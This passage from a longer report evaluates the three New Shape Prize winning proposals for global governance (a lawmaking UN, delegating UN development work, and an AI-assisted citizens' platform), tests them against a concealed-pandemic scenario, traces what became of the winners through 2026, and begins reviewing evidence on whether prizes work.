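An agency with power over states needs their consent, and the winners dealt with that problem in different ways. Augusto Lopez-Claros, Maja Groff and Arthur Dahl wanted a UN that could overrule a state, and were ready to found it without the great powers. Natalie Samarasinghe looked for changes that governments could accept without amending the UN Charter. Soushiant Zanganehpour wanted to build new institutions online, outside governments, until they were popular enough to compete with the old ones. All of them developed their ideas further after 2018, so later versions differ in places from what the jury read.

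### A UN that could make law

Lopez-Claros was an economist at Georgetown University and the World Bank, Groff an international lawyer in The Hague, and Dahl a retired UN environment official. Their proposal, *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, drew on a revision of the UN Charter that the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn worked out in the 1950s and 1960s.

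In the General Assembly every member has one vote, and on most subjects the Assembly can only make recommendations. The team would let it pass laws that bind states, at first only on peace, security and the global environment. The Charter would list these powers, and a review every five years could extend them. A state's seats would depend on its population:

| Population | States | Seats each | Total seats |
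|---|---|---|---|
| Over 300 million | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| 160–300 million | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 70–160 million | 11 | 10 | 110 |
| 40–70 million | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 20–40 million | 22 | 4 | 88 |
| 10–20 million | 31 | 3 | 93 |
| 1–10 million | 66 | 2 | 132 |
| Under 1 million | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 193 | | 758 |

China, India and the United States would together go from less than 2 per cent of the votes to 16 per cent. The 106 smallest states, which hold 55 per cent of the votes today, would drop to 23 per cent. Small countries would still have more seats per person than large ones, with one seat for about 340,000 people in Iceland compared with one for about 35 million in China. The team also tried counting economic size, but that gave China and the United States a very large share of the seats.

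National legislatures would choose the representatives for the first eight years. Voters would elect half of them for the next eight years, and all of them after that. This last stage is hard to reconcile with the competition's rules, which excluded models that depended on every state becoming a democracy. China would have to hold a national election for 40 seats, and the proposal doesn't explain what would happen if a government refused to hold one or allowed only its own candidates to stand.

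A second chamber of civil society organisations would sit alongside the Assembly, with each organisation representing a cause, such as human rights, rather than a country. It would start as an advisory body, which would not require a Charter amendment.

An Executive Council of 24 would replace the Security Council, and no member would have a veto. The three most populous states would sit on it permanently, eight seats would rotate among the next 16, and the Assembly would choose the other 13 members from the remaining states. An important decision would need 16 votes, including a majority of the eight most populous members and a majority of the other 16. Any four of those eight could therefore block a decision, as could any nine members.

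Under these rules, only two of the five current veto-holders, China and the United States, would keep permanent seats. Russia, the ninth most populous country, would be on the Council about half the time. Britain and France, with fewer than 70 million people each, would have to compete with about 170 other states for the 13 elected seats.

The International Court of Justice settles disputes between states, but it can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and just 71 had accepted it in general terms. The new Charter would make its jurisdiction compulsory. Every member would also have to join the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. People who had exhausted the courts of their own country could take a human rights complaint to a new tribunal, whose rulings would bind governments. A more powerful UN could violate people's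 rights, so a Bill of Rights would limit its actions. A special chamber at one or more of the international courts would prosecute corruption when national authorities were unwilling or unable to.

A state that defied the courts would face sanctions and, as a last resort, a UN army. The standing force would have 500,000 to a million volunteers, with a reserve of 1.2 to 2.4 million. No country could supply more than 3 per cent of the personnel, and the force would have no bases in the eight most populous states. All states would disarm together over about ten years, under inspection, until they kept only what they needed for self-defence.

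Lopez-Claros and colleagues estimated that 800,000 troops would cost about $70 billion a year, compared with the $8–9 billion that the UN was spending on peacekeeping. That is $87,500 per soldier, which seems low for a force with the latest weapons, since the United States was spending more than $400,000 for each person on active duty. Every member would fund the new system with a fixed share of its VAT or other indirect taxes, much as EU members do. A contribution of 0.1 per cent of world output would have raised $75.5 billion in 2016. The army alone would use 93 per cent of this, so the actual rate would have to be higher.

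The team wanted a world conference in 2020 to start the process, followed by a formal review of the Charter. If any of the five permanent members refused to ratify the outcome, the Assembly would press for an end to the requirement that all five ratify, although any of them could block that change too. As a last resort, a majority of states would found a new organisation under a new Charter, just as governments had created the International Criminal Court without the support of some great powers.

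This last resort shows how hard the plan would be to carry out. The United States, China and Russia have never joined the International Criminal Court, and an organisation for preventing nuclear war would be of little use without them. In her own winning entry, *A Truly Global Partnership*, Samarasinghe (2018) made much the same objection to plans of this kind. She called Security Council reform a "red herring", because no new structure could make up for a lack of political will. She also warned that a rapid transformation could produce a "two-speed system" that only some states joined.

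Lopez-Claros and colleagues answered such doubts by arguing that what looks impossible now may look different in a few years, especially after a severe crisis. In 1938 something like the European Union would have been unthinkable, yet its forerunner, the European Coal and Steel Community, was created in 1951. The example is fair, but the Second World War came in between, and a system for preventing catastrophes loses much of its value if the world has to suffer one before adopting it.

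Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff later added smaller steps to their proposal. Their 2019 text, which has the same title and follows a format set by the foundation, separates what governments could do soon from what required a new Charter. Another part of that text, on the International Environment Forum's website, recommends a world parliamentary assembly as a first step towards a lawmaking General Assembly. The 2018 entry did not include this intermediate step.

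### A UN that handed over its work

Samarasinghe ran the United Nations Association – UK, a charity that campaigns for a stronger UN. She thought the UN did too much development work, which took up roughly three-quarters of its funding and two-thirds of its staff. In her view, local organisations, charities and companies could often do this work better and more cheaply. Meanwhile, the UN's refugee agency was short of two-thirds of its budget.

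Under her plan, the UN would hand over most of its development work. Each agency would decide which of its tasks others could do and advertise them on a public portal. Registered businesses, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and youth groups would bid for the contracts. The winning bidder would consult the people the work was meant to help, then agree a timetable with the agency. For example, an agency that trained farmers in Malawi might hire a Malawian co-operative to take over the courses, lend it money and staff for a few years, and then leave.

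The UN would keep the work that others could not easily do, including mediation, peace and security, human rights, large humanitarian emergencies, and setting international laws and standards in fields such as aviation safety. Samarasinghe expected development agencies to "eventually close" as they handed over their tasks. She wanted the UN to use the resources this saved to do more in a crisis.

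She also proposed doubling the membership of the agencies' governing bodies, which now consist of states, and dividing the new places equally among businesses, NGOs and youth organisations. An agency with 193 member states would gain 64 members from each group, and the board of the World Food Programme would grow from 36 members to 72. Her model was the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers have shared decisions with governments since 1919.

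States would control admission. Companies would have to belong to the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business, and NGOs would need existing UN accreditation. The five regional groups of states would each nominate 20 candidates in every category, giving 100 candidates for the 64 seats in each. Candidates would need the votes of two-thirds of the states to be elected, and would serve for five years, with one more term possible.

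If each of the 385 members in the larger example had one vote, the 193 states would have exactly enough votes for a simple majority. A two-thirds majority would require 257 votes, so 129 members could block it. Businesses and NGOs would together have 128 votes, one too few to block a decision, but they could do so with the youth organisations. Samarasinghe accepted that wider membership could slow decisions down, but argued that people who have helped to make a decision are more likely to carry it out. UNA-UK repeated this argument during the COVID-19 pandemic.

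The plan's main advantage is that it needs no Charter amendment. An agency's members can change its rules, although in some agencies they would have to amend a constitution to do so. Samarasinghe relied mainly on the prospect of sharing the costs to persuade governments to share power. She wrote that ten companies with revenues of $5 billion each would raise $500 million by paying 0.01 per cent of that a year, but they would actually raise $5 million.

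Samarasinghe made the same mistake on a larger scale with a proposed fee for members of the Global Compact. She took $16.1 trillion as the value of the large companies that might pay, assumed that 40 per cent of them were members, and charged them 0.01 per cent of their value. She got $64.5 billion, more than the whole UN system cost in a year, but the correct answer is about $0.65 billion. She said the example only illustrated what was possible, but both figures were a hundred times too high, and they stayed in the proposal through every round of judging. With the correct figures, governments would gain much less in return for half the seats.

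Samarasinghe thought the biggest risk was that the new system would favour some organisations over others. For example, a company might help an agency decide which work to put out to tender and then bid for it. Policy Innovations' *Multi-Stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism* had already raised the general worry about business influence, in response to a World Economic Forum scheme. Samarasinghe's safeguards included minimum standards, independent vetting and published performance assessments. But states could ignore the vetting advice, and although she suggested using the expertise of members who were not bidding, she didn't bar bidders from the decision.

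A more serious objection, given the purpose of the prize, is that her plan would leave the most dangerous decisions to the same governments that make them now. The five permanent members of the Security Council would keep their vetoes, and nuclear-armed states would face no new constraints. Samarasinghe replied that the Council would matter less over time, because businesses, NGOs and local groups would prevent more crises before they reached it. That is plausible for civil wars that grow out of poverty or bad government, but much less plausible for a confrontation between nuclear powers, which development contractors could do little to prevent.

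### A platform for citizens' proposals

*AI-Supported Global Governance through Bottom-Up Deliberation* (Zanganehpour 2018) argued that representatives were the problem, because leaders who make sacrifices for the common good risk their careers, while citizens have more to lose from global disasters and are readier to compromise. It proposed that citizens write policies themselves. Zanganehpour also ran Swae, a company developing software for this purpose, and named it as a model for one of the proposal's tools.

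Suppose a nurse in Lima thinks that every hospital in the world should publish its unexplained pneumonia cases daily. She first gets a digital identity, recorded on a blockchain, which shows that she is a real person without revealing her name to other users. She types in her idea, and the software looks for supporting facts, corrects her language and suggests a clearer structure.

Other users then debate and improve her draft. For this step, Zanganehpour had in mind a tool like Pol.is, which asks people to agree or disagree with one another's short statements and groups those who answer alike. Imagine that 80 per cent of users care most about early warning and 20 per cent about privacy. A proposal to publish each patient's age and district has the support of 95 per cent of the larger group and 5 per cent of the smaller one, or 77 per cent overall. A proposal to publish only daily totals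 has the support of 72 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one, or just under 72 per cent overall. The first would win a simple vote, but the software would show that only the second has majority support in both groups.

A simulator would estimate the costs and side effects. If the nurse's proposal were popular enough, it would go to a "ministry of ideas", where citizens would score it against others, and then to a citizens' parliament. People could vote there themselves or lend their votes to someone they trusted on health, and take them back at any time. Zanganehpour also wanted a global parliament of mayors, who would need the approval of a majority of their residents, and an online court for people who agreed to accept its rulings.

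Nothing in the entry obliged decision-makers to respond, so the nurse would then have to hope that a government took notice. Popular proposals would "compete" with those of today's leaders, and a public tracker would show whether officials had carried out the ones they approved. MIT Solve's *Swae for Cities*, a profile of the company from about 2020, describes a later version in which ideas with enough support would go to a review and policymakers would have to give a public reason for choosing one over another.

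The AI would have done less in 2018 than the entry's title suggests. Software could then correct grammar, search for documents, group similar opinions and flag abusive words, but no program could reliably turn a few notes into a sound policy. The simulator was much more ambitious, because it needed a dependable model of how policies affect whole societies. In about 2020, MIT Solve still listed Swae's AI writing editor and its tool for detecting bias as in progress.

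A 2019 consultation on another platform, the commercial participation site CitizenLab, shows what was practical. According to Nesta, a British innovation charity, young people submitted 1,700 ideas on climate change and cast about 32,000 votes. Staff sorted the most popular ideas into 15 themes by hand and the software then grouped similar ideas under them, but people still had to judge which ideas were good.

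Language models can now do most of the drafting and summarising that Zanganehpour described, but this doesn't give the nurse any more influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the gains from AI in public deliberation will stay partial and fragile without trained staff, public platforms and protection for minority voices. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leaders create "docking points", places in the official process where someone has to consider the public's conclusions.

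The best argument against Zanganehpour's plan is that governments could ignore it. He replied that the platform would expose the gap between what people want and what their leaders claim they want, and that its institutions would gain authority as more people used them. He cited citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in Canada and the Netherlands, where even members on the losing side accepted the result because they trusted the process.

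None of the three assemblies changed the voting system, which supports his critics. The British Columbia assembly's plan won 58 per cent in a referendum that required 60, Ontario's voters rejected theirs, and the Dutch government shelved its assembly's advice. The assemblies were also very different from an open website with millions of anonymous users, because each had between 100 and 160 members who met in person for months.

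Zanganehpour anticipated two other objections. One was that a crowd might turn on a minority. He replied that the platform would reject proposals that violated human rights, using AI to search for derogatory words, but a proposal can take away a group's rights in polite language. The other was that people might create fake accounts. He replied that each user would have a verified identity, but someone has to verify it, and one of his own examples, Estonia's digital residency scheme, relies on a government. He planned to test everything in small pilots first, which would at least reveal such problems early.

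### A pandemic that a major power conceals

Suppose a dangerous new virus appears in a country with nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the Security Council and more than 300 million people. Its government silences the doctors who notice and assures other countries that nothing is wrong. If cases double every four days, four weeks of concealment multiply them by 128. International health rules already required governments to report such an outbreak in 2018, but the World Health Organization (WHO) could not send investigators without permission or punish a state for refusing. The three plans would change the position as follows:

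| | Lopez-Claros and colleagues | Samarasinghe | Zanganehpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act? | The Executive Council, with 16 of 24 votes | WHO, with businesses, NGOs and youth groups among its members | Doctors, other citizens and mayors |
| Who could block? | The concealing state with three allies among the eight most populous members | The concealing state, by refusing entry | The concealing state, by cutting access, and any government, by ignoring the platform |
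| What would enforce the decision? | Court orders, sanctions and, in the last resort, a UN army | Publicity and pressure from other members | Publicity |

Lopez-Claros and colleagues did not include health among the subjects on which the Assembly could make law, so the Executive Council would first have to treat a government's concealment of an outbreak as a threat to security. This is plausible, since the Security Council described Ebola as such a threat in 2014. According to *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*, a panel at the foundation's Forum recalled that the same outbreak had pushed the UN into creating an emergency health mission. But the countries worst affected by Ebola wanted help, unlike a government that is hiding an outbreak.

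The Council could demand entry for investigators, and another state could take the case to the International Court of Justice. If the government still refused, sanctions might work, but they would also hurt the countries that imposed them. The army would be of little use, because it would have no nuclear weapons and no sensible Council would order it into a country that had them. The threat of force would become credible only after the great powers had disarmed, so the plan's power to enforce decisions against them depends on whether they have already accepted its most difficult demand.

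Samarasinghe's changes might reveal the outbreak sooner. An airline, an insurer or a medical charity with staff in the country could raise the alarm as a full member of WHO. But companies with factories there would have good reason to keep quiet. New members would also need a two-thirds vote, so the government and 64 friendly states could keep a troublesome charity out. She would leave each agency's powers almost unchanged, so WHO still could not send in its investigators without permission. If the matter went to the Security Council, the state hiding the outbreak could veto any action.

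On Zanganehpour's platform, a doctor could describe the outbreak anonymously, and people elsewhere could compare the account with what they were seeing in their own hospitals. Mayors could begin screening travellers without waiting for their national governments, where national law allowed it. But people would need time to debate and rank proposals while the virus spread, and the platform could spread false rumours as well as true warnings. The government could also prevent the doctor from posting by blocking the site or refusing digital identities to people it distrusted.

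## What became of the winners, the finalists and the foundation's plan?

The Global Challenges Foundation had promised to help develop good ideas as well as reward them, and it started doing so within weeks of the awards. According to the Paris Peace Forum's project catalogue entry, *The New Shape Process (NSP)* (2018), the follow-up programme began in June 2018 with five international working groups. They had about four months to refine or add to ideas from the competition before presenting the results in Paris in November.

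### Five working groups

The foundation opened applications for the groups at its Stockholm forum in May. Common Home of Humanity, the team behind the planetary condominium, reports that the foundation chose five groups whose proposals could become operational, legitimate and viable. Viability had counted for little in the competition, and the foundation began to press people on it only after awarding the prizes.

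A group did not have to have won the prize to be one of the five. Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff, who wanted to rewrite the UN Charter, led one of them. Common Home of Humanity was a finalist that did not win. Together First had not entered the competition. People who met at the Stockholm forum started it as a campaign, and UNA-UK, the charity Natalie Samarasinghe ran, coordinated it.

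None of these three stated its funding when it described the programme. If the foundation had divided the $3.2 million left over from the prize fund equally among the five groups, each would have had $640,000 for four months' work, more than any winner received. They could hardly have spent that much, so the programme probably accounts for only part of the money.

The groups' proposals fill most of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Quarterly Report #7, November 2018* (2018), which Julien Leyre and Elizabeth Ng edited. Its title, *From idea to prototype*, overstates how developed the plans were, since nobody could test them.

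French President Emmanuel Macron had convened the Paris Peace Forum to mark the centenary of the end of the First World War. Heads of state opened it, and the groups then had stands and short speaking slots among some 120 projects. According to UNA-UK's *Together First campaign launched at Paris Peace Forum* (2018), the campaign asked visitors to cast a "veto" on the state of the world and signed up hundreds of supporters, including three Nobel Peace Prize winners. Neither UNA-UK nor the Lopez-Claros team reported that a government had taken up a proposal there.

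On 15 February 2019 Lopez-Claros and colleagues defended selected parts of their plan in Stockholm before a panel of outside experts convened by the foundation. The foundation does not seem to have published the panel's verdict. It invited the team back in October to discuss further work, so the panel presumably did not dismiss the plan. The verdict would have been valuable because the panel saw a more developed version than the prize jury had and did not have to rank it against 13 others. Neither the foundation nor anyone else appears to have published an evaluation of the prize as a whole.

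### From a prize entry to a draft Charter

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff used the foundation's follow-up support to add two sustainability researchers, a Guatemalan anti-corruption judge and a former president of Bolivia to their team, according to the International Environment Forum's *Paris Peace Forum and Global Governance* (2018). In late 2018 they spoke to students at Sciences Po in Paris, members of the British Parliament, chief justices in New Delhi and a think tank in Washington. Besides the prize, Bahá'í connections helped them find audiences. Dahl's organisation, the International Environment Forum, has close ties to the Bahá'í community, which hosted an event for the team in New York, and a parliamentary group on the Bahá'í faith invited them to Westminster.

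Cambridge University Press published their book in January 2020 and made it free to read online. Its chapter *Some Immediate Steps Forward* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) describes several ways reform might come about. On the "rational trajectory", governments would see the crises coming and call a conference to review the Charter. On the "business as usual" trajectory, they would do too little, too late. The team's prize entry had proposed a world conference for 2020, but none was held that year, when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

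By the autumn of 2019 the working group was becoming a permanent organisation, the Global Governance Forum, with Lopez-Claros as its executive director. According to Lopez-Claros (2025), in an interview with a French research centre titled *A Second United Nations Charter*, the Forum assembled a group of experts in 2022. In August 2023 it issued a call for Charter reform, which 20 Nobel laureates endorsed, and in September 2024, after 18 months of drafting, it presented a complete new Charter. The Forum names Dahl among the contributors. The latest version is the Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2026), dated May 2026.

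Democracy Without Borders, whose director also contributed to the draft, reports that a set of protocols running to more than 100 pages has since filled in details such as funding. The design has changed a good deal since the jury saw it:

| | Prize entry, 2018 | Draft Charter and protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Main security body | Executive Council of 24 | Security Council of 25 |
| Permanent seats | China, India, United States | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
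| Veto | None | Kept, but two assemblies could override it in exceptional cases |
| Environment | Laws passed by the General Assembly | A 54-member Earth System Council to coordinate policy and oversee treaties |
| Funding | A fixed share of each state's indirect taxes | Uniform contributions linked to national income |

Most of these changes make the plan easier for the great powers to accept. But a veto protects a country much less if others can override it, and all five permanent members would still have to ratify that change.

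Lopez-Claros has a reasonable answer to the objection that nobody will adopt the draft soon. He calls it a work in progress and wants the text ready before the next global crisis, when there may be less time and money to write one. On this view, one can't judge the draft by whether anyone has used it yet, but almost any unused plan could be defended in the same way.

The Global Governance Forum was still active in the autumn of 2026. The *Photo gallery* on its website shows Lopez-Claros with the head of a UN research centre in New York in September. A week earlier, the Pope's secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, had received a copy of the draft at a meeting at the Vatican. The Forum's expert group on collective security and disarmament had met for the second time in July.

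### Samarasinghe and the UN's 75th anniversary

Samarasinghe's winning entry would have given businesses, charities and youth groups half the seats on the governing bodies of UN agencies. Together First, which she co-founded, took up a broader and less specific cause. In launching the campaign, UNA-UK said that most attempts at reform had stalled "not for a lack of ideas, but because of the political realities". That is close to the opposite of the assumption behind the New Shape Prize, and it came from a campaign that the foundation was paying for. (Together First then put out a call for ideas anyway.)

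Its organisers tried to take the politics seriously by planning commissions to work out which reforms were feasible, and campaigns tailored to each. In *How to Save the World*, a report for Together First published by UNA-UK, the Oxford-based UN expert Sam Daws identified ten barriers to putting global solutions into practice and suggested ways around them. More than 150 non-governmental organisations joined Together First. According to SIGBI's *Together First*, a page by one of the supporting groups, the foundation provided core funding for UNA-UK and managed the process jointly with it. This made the foundation a partner in the work, whereas a prize sponsor normally keeps its distance from the contestants.

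The campaign wanted world leaders to "discuss, agree and initiate" reforms when they marked the UN's 75th anniversary in September 2020. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, launched a consultation known as UN75 in January 2020. According to UN News' *Citizens globally affirm belief in international cooperation* (2021), the resulting survey found overwhelming public faith in countries working together. The leaders adopted a declaration. Its main instruction on reform was a request for recommendations from Guterres, which UNA-UK says were due within a year. He published them as *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021.

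UNA-UK says that Together First's priorities "were reflected" in both the consultation and Guterres's report. This may well be true, but it is hard to know how much credit the campaign deserves, because UNA-UK was judging its own work and many other groups were asking for a more open UN at the same time. Samarasinghe was also chief of strategy for UN75, according to *Organisation*, the Global Challenges Foundation's page about its staff and advisers. That makes her influence more plausible, though more of it may have come through her UN job than through the campaign.

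In one of its reports, Together First argued for a UN civil society champion, a single advocate within the system for outside groups, which is a much smaller request than half the seats. Samarasinghe later directed global advocacy for the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded, and is now a senior adviser to the Global Challenges Foundation.

### Swae moves into the office

Soushiant Zanganehpour put his $600,000 into Swae, the company building software for citizens' proposals. In an application for another prize in about 2020, which MIT Solve published, Swae reported 20,000 users, $100,000 in revenue to date and enough money for one more year. It had just lost nearly 60 per cent of its revenue because of the pandemic. Swae was spending $500,000 to $600,000 a year, so the New Shape award would have covered little more than a year of its spending.

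A citizens' parliament had no obvious customer, so Swae sold mostly to organisations that wanted suggestions from their own people, charging $5 to $15 per user per month. Etihad Airways ran a company-wide pilot, and the Canadian branch of Doctors Without Borders also tried the platform. Swae's work with the city government of Ciudad Juárez in Mexico was closer to the original idea. In January 2022 Swae raised a further C$750,000, as reported in T-Net's *Vancouver Tech Startup Swae Closes $750K Seed Financing Round* (2022). By then it presented itself as a service for turning employees' ideas into decisions, and the clients it named included a medical laboratory firm, an insurer and the UN.

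The latest figures come from *Soushiant Zanganehpour*, an undated biography published by Foresight, a Canadian business accelerator. According to the biography, Swae had more than 100,000 users and $1 million in revenue over four years, and received more than $2 million in funding. Swae had grown, but in 2020 it had hoped for 100 million daily users within five years. The revenue comes to about $10 per user, the price of two months' subscription at the lowest rate, so most people probably used the software only briefly or for free.

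The same biography lists the "governments of Mexico and Chile" among the users, but Swae's earlier application mentioned only Ciudad Juárez and an association of Chilean cities and mayors, so the listing doesn't establish that either country adopted the platform nationally. Another user was COP28, the UN climate conference of December 2023, so Swae probably operated until at least around then. It is unclear whether it still does. The biography describes both the company's work and Zanganehpour's role in the past tense, which suggests that he has moved on and perhaps that the company has closed.

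### The foundation finds partners

Soon after the New Shape Prize, the foundation ran one more, far smaller competition, the Educators' Challenge. According to *Ten winners at The Educators' Challenge Awards*, the Global Challenges Foundation's press release for a ceremony in London in May 2019, teachers, journalists, game developers and others sent in 72 entries from 30 countries. Ten of them won $5,000 each. The $50,000 total was one thirty-sixth of what the New Shape winners had received, but about one entry in seven won an award, compared with one in 901 for the New Shape Prize.

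The Educators' Challenge was also better suited to a prize, because teachers can try out a new curriculum or a game about democracy without international agreement. One of the ten awards went to a leadership course led by Joachim Monkelbaan, who had joined the Lopez-Claros team the year before, so the foundation was already dealing with some of the same people again.

From 2019 the foundation worked increasingly through other organisations. That June it co-sponsored a conference on reforming security, justice and economic institutions with the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. The Stimson Center's *Background Brief for the Global Policy Dialogue* (2019) explains the thinking behind the event, which was that reformers should form coalitions, look for deals that link one issue to another, and build momentum with early wins on easier questions. In the brief, the foundation described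 itself as facilitating reform "in collaboration with others". In March 2022 it helped to convene a similar meeting on Guterres's *Our Common Agenda* (Stimson Center, 2022). By then it was responding to proposals from within the UN rather than looking for a replacement.

The Global Challenges Foundation once wanted a single structure for all the great risks but now supports many separate plans. On its *Initiatives* page, the foundation writes that "no single entity will be able to develop and implement the perfect solution" and lists 28 current partners. They include the Global Governance Forum, the Stimson Center, Democracy Without Borders and the UN secretary-general's office. Others campaign for a treaty on fossil fuels or for making large-scale destruction of nature an international crime. Neither Common Home of Humanity nor Swae is among the partners.

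The Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026) announced in April that the foundation had also joined the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of philanthropies hosted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Before the foundation joined, the consortium had awarded more than $5 million to twelve projects, chosen from more than 500 applications. The new round offers grants of $50,000 to $1 million, with decisions due in late 2026. Unlike New Shape entrants, the winners will receive the money before they do the work. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) requires applicants to show a "clear, plausible link" between their activities and lower risk.

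The Article 109 Coalition is the partner most directly connected to the prize's original purpose. It is named after the article of the UN Charter that allows for a general conference to review the Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference, so no single state can prevent it from meeting, but each of the five permanent members can block any Charter changes it recommends. The coalition started informally in Nairobi in May 2024 and launched officially in New York in September 2025. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* (2025) confirms that the foundation supports the coalition.

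The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the General Assembly would vote for a conference in 2027 and the conference would open in 2030. The coalition needs the votes of 129 states. Brazil, India and South Africa have called for Charter reform, and according to the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years*, so have the leaders of Kazakhstan, Barbados and Ukraine. These six countries are a start, but giving a speech in favour of reform is much easier for a government than casting a vote that commits it to years of negotiation. In *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (June 2026), Bellion-Jourdan was still looking for realistic ways to reach a conference, and argued that governments' habit of treating negotiations as something to win or lose was part of the problem.

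### What would have happened without the prize?

The competition and the funding that followed it had different effects, which are easy to confuse. The foundation could have paid for working groups, campaigns and conferences without holding a worldwide contest. Only the results that depended on the contest can be credited to the prize: the entries written for it, the introductions it led to, the publicity and the three awards.

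The prize's most certain effect was to get proposals written. Few people write 9,000 words on world institutions unprompted, so most of the 2,702 entries probably would not exist without it. But several of the leading ideas drew on earlier work. Lopez-Claros and his colleagues built on a mid-twentieth-century proposal to revise the UN Charter. Paulo Magalhães of Common Home of Humanity had co-edited a book on treating the Earth's stable state as a common heritage in 2016, the year the competition opened. The Stimson Center traces a "UN Global Partnership", intended to draw businesses and civil society into the UN's work, to an international commission under Madeleine Albright and Ibrahim Gambari that reported in 2015. Without the prize there would have been fewer proposals and less detail, but a reader in 2026 could still have found most of the main ideas.

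The prize probably made more difference to organisations. The Global Governance Forum grew directly out of a working group that the foundation supported. The Forum's founders were experienced enough to have written their book without the prize, but they probably would not have built a permanent organisation so soon. A direct grant might have had the same result, if the foundation had known to offer one to these three people, an economist, a retired official and a lawyer who lived in different countries.

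Swae already existed as a project in 2016, so the prize did not create it, but without the $600,000 award it might not have survived long enough to find its later customers. By about 2020 the company had earned $100,000 and secured $175,000 from angel investors, which together would have covered roughly six months at its rate of spending, although Zanganehpour had also put in his own money and a smaller company could have spent less. The product that the award helped to build, however, was for employers and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

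The prize's effect on campaigns is harder to judge. Together First began among people the prize had brought to Stockholm, so it would not have existed in the same form without the prize. But the anniversary would have attracted campaigners anyway, and a coalition called UN2020 was already lobbying for public involvement in the summit. Samarasinghe had also co-founded an earlier campaign, 1 for 7 Billion, to open up the selection of the UN secretary-general. UNA-UK would probably have run some similar campaign without the prize, but with less money and fewer partners.

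The prize contributed less to the Article 109 Coalition. The Global Governance Forum acknowledges that people have supported a review conference for decades, and that member states debated one as early as 1955. An advisory board appointed by Guterres recommended such a conference before the coalition existed. The coalition also has other backers, including the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy that has pledged A$1.7 million. It would probably have formed without the New Shape Prize, but with no fully drafted Charter to show governments that ask what a conference might produce.

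No international institution appears to have adopted any of the three winning designs by late 2026. The closest case is Portugal's 2021 climate law, which commits its government to seek UN recognition of a stable climate as a common heritage of humankind, the central idea of the finalist Common Home of Humanity. The law does not oblige other governments to agree. The group is based in Porto, and Magalhães had promoted the idea in Portugal for years before he entered the competition. Reaching the final may have added to his standing with legislators, but the law would most likely have included the clause anyway.

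## Can a prize find a good design for an institution?

No institution had adopted a winning design by late 2026, but that doesn't prove the designs were bad, because governments might have ignored good ones too. Researchers have studied whether contests can identify good designs mostly with machines, medical research and company suggestion schemes, so the lessons for world institutions are indirect.

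Prizes tend to work when the sponsor can test whether someone has reached the goal, when many different people might reach it, and when nobody gets paid for falling short. The Ansari XPRIZE met all these conditions. According to The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, its chief judge went through the measurable requirements for altitude, schedule and reusability and concluded that SpaceShipOne had far exceeded them.

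The New Shape Prize had plenty of possible solvers but no way to test their designs, so the foundation could only pay for a convincing description of success. In the prize's favour, Rethink Priorities, a research group that reviewed the evidence on prizes for the funder Open Philanthropy, reports a common rule of thumb that prizes suit fields where markets produce too little innovation. Institutional design fits this rule well because nobody can patent or sell a UN Charter.

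### Ploughs, medals and the value of a test

Rethink Priorities found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, and it concerns farm machinery. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, examined the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual competitions between 1839 and 1939, when 15,032 inventions competed and the society made 1,986 awards. They compared entries and patents across types of machine according to what the society had offered for each type that year.

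An extra medal was associated with about 12 per cent more entries, and doubling the prize money with 7 per cent more. The useful evidence on patents comes from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, so it could not simply have been favouring fields where inventors were already busy. In those years an extra medal was associated with 8 per cent more patents, and doubling the money with less than 1 per cent more. Over the whole century the effect on patents was not statistically significant. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded in their 2011 working paper that the gains did not come from inventors switching fields, but in the published version (2012) they accepted that switching explained part of them.

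Money mattered so little partly because the average cash award covered about a third of the price of a single machine. The society's approval was worth more, since a manufacturer could advertise it, and farmers trusted it because engineers had tested the machines. The engineers ran harvesters on a working farm and measured the force needed to pull each plough. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. They kept the competition open and gave the medal to an improved machine the next year.

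Such trials were expensive, at about £2,000 a year in the 1870s. By the mid-1850s the society had more entries than it could test, so it began testing one group of machines each year. The Global Challenges Foundation also had more entries than anyone could examine closely, but it ran no trials. A New Shape award showed that a jury had preferred a proposal, which is much less useful to a foreign ministry than the result of a plough trial was to a farmer.

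Evidence from another British society is less favourable to prizes. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand awards by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually skipped the prizes and took out patents. Designers of institutions can't patent their designs, but someone with a practical UN reform might still prefer to take it straight to a government.

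### How much work should $5 million buy?

Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys economists' standard model of contests. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) explains that in the version named after the economist Gordon Tullock, an entrant's chance of winning is proportional to effort.

Suppose *n* equally able people compete for one prize worth *V*. If one of them spends *x* and the others spend *Y* between them, that entrant wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *Y*) and expects a profit of *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. It pays to keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to expected winnings, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. Equal entrants all spend the same amount, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and therefore

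*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

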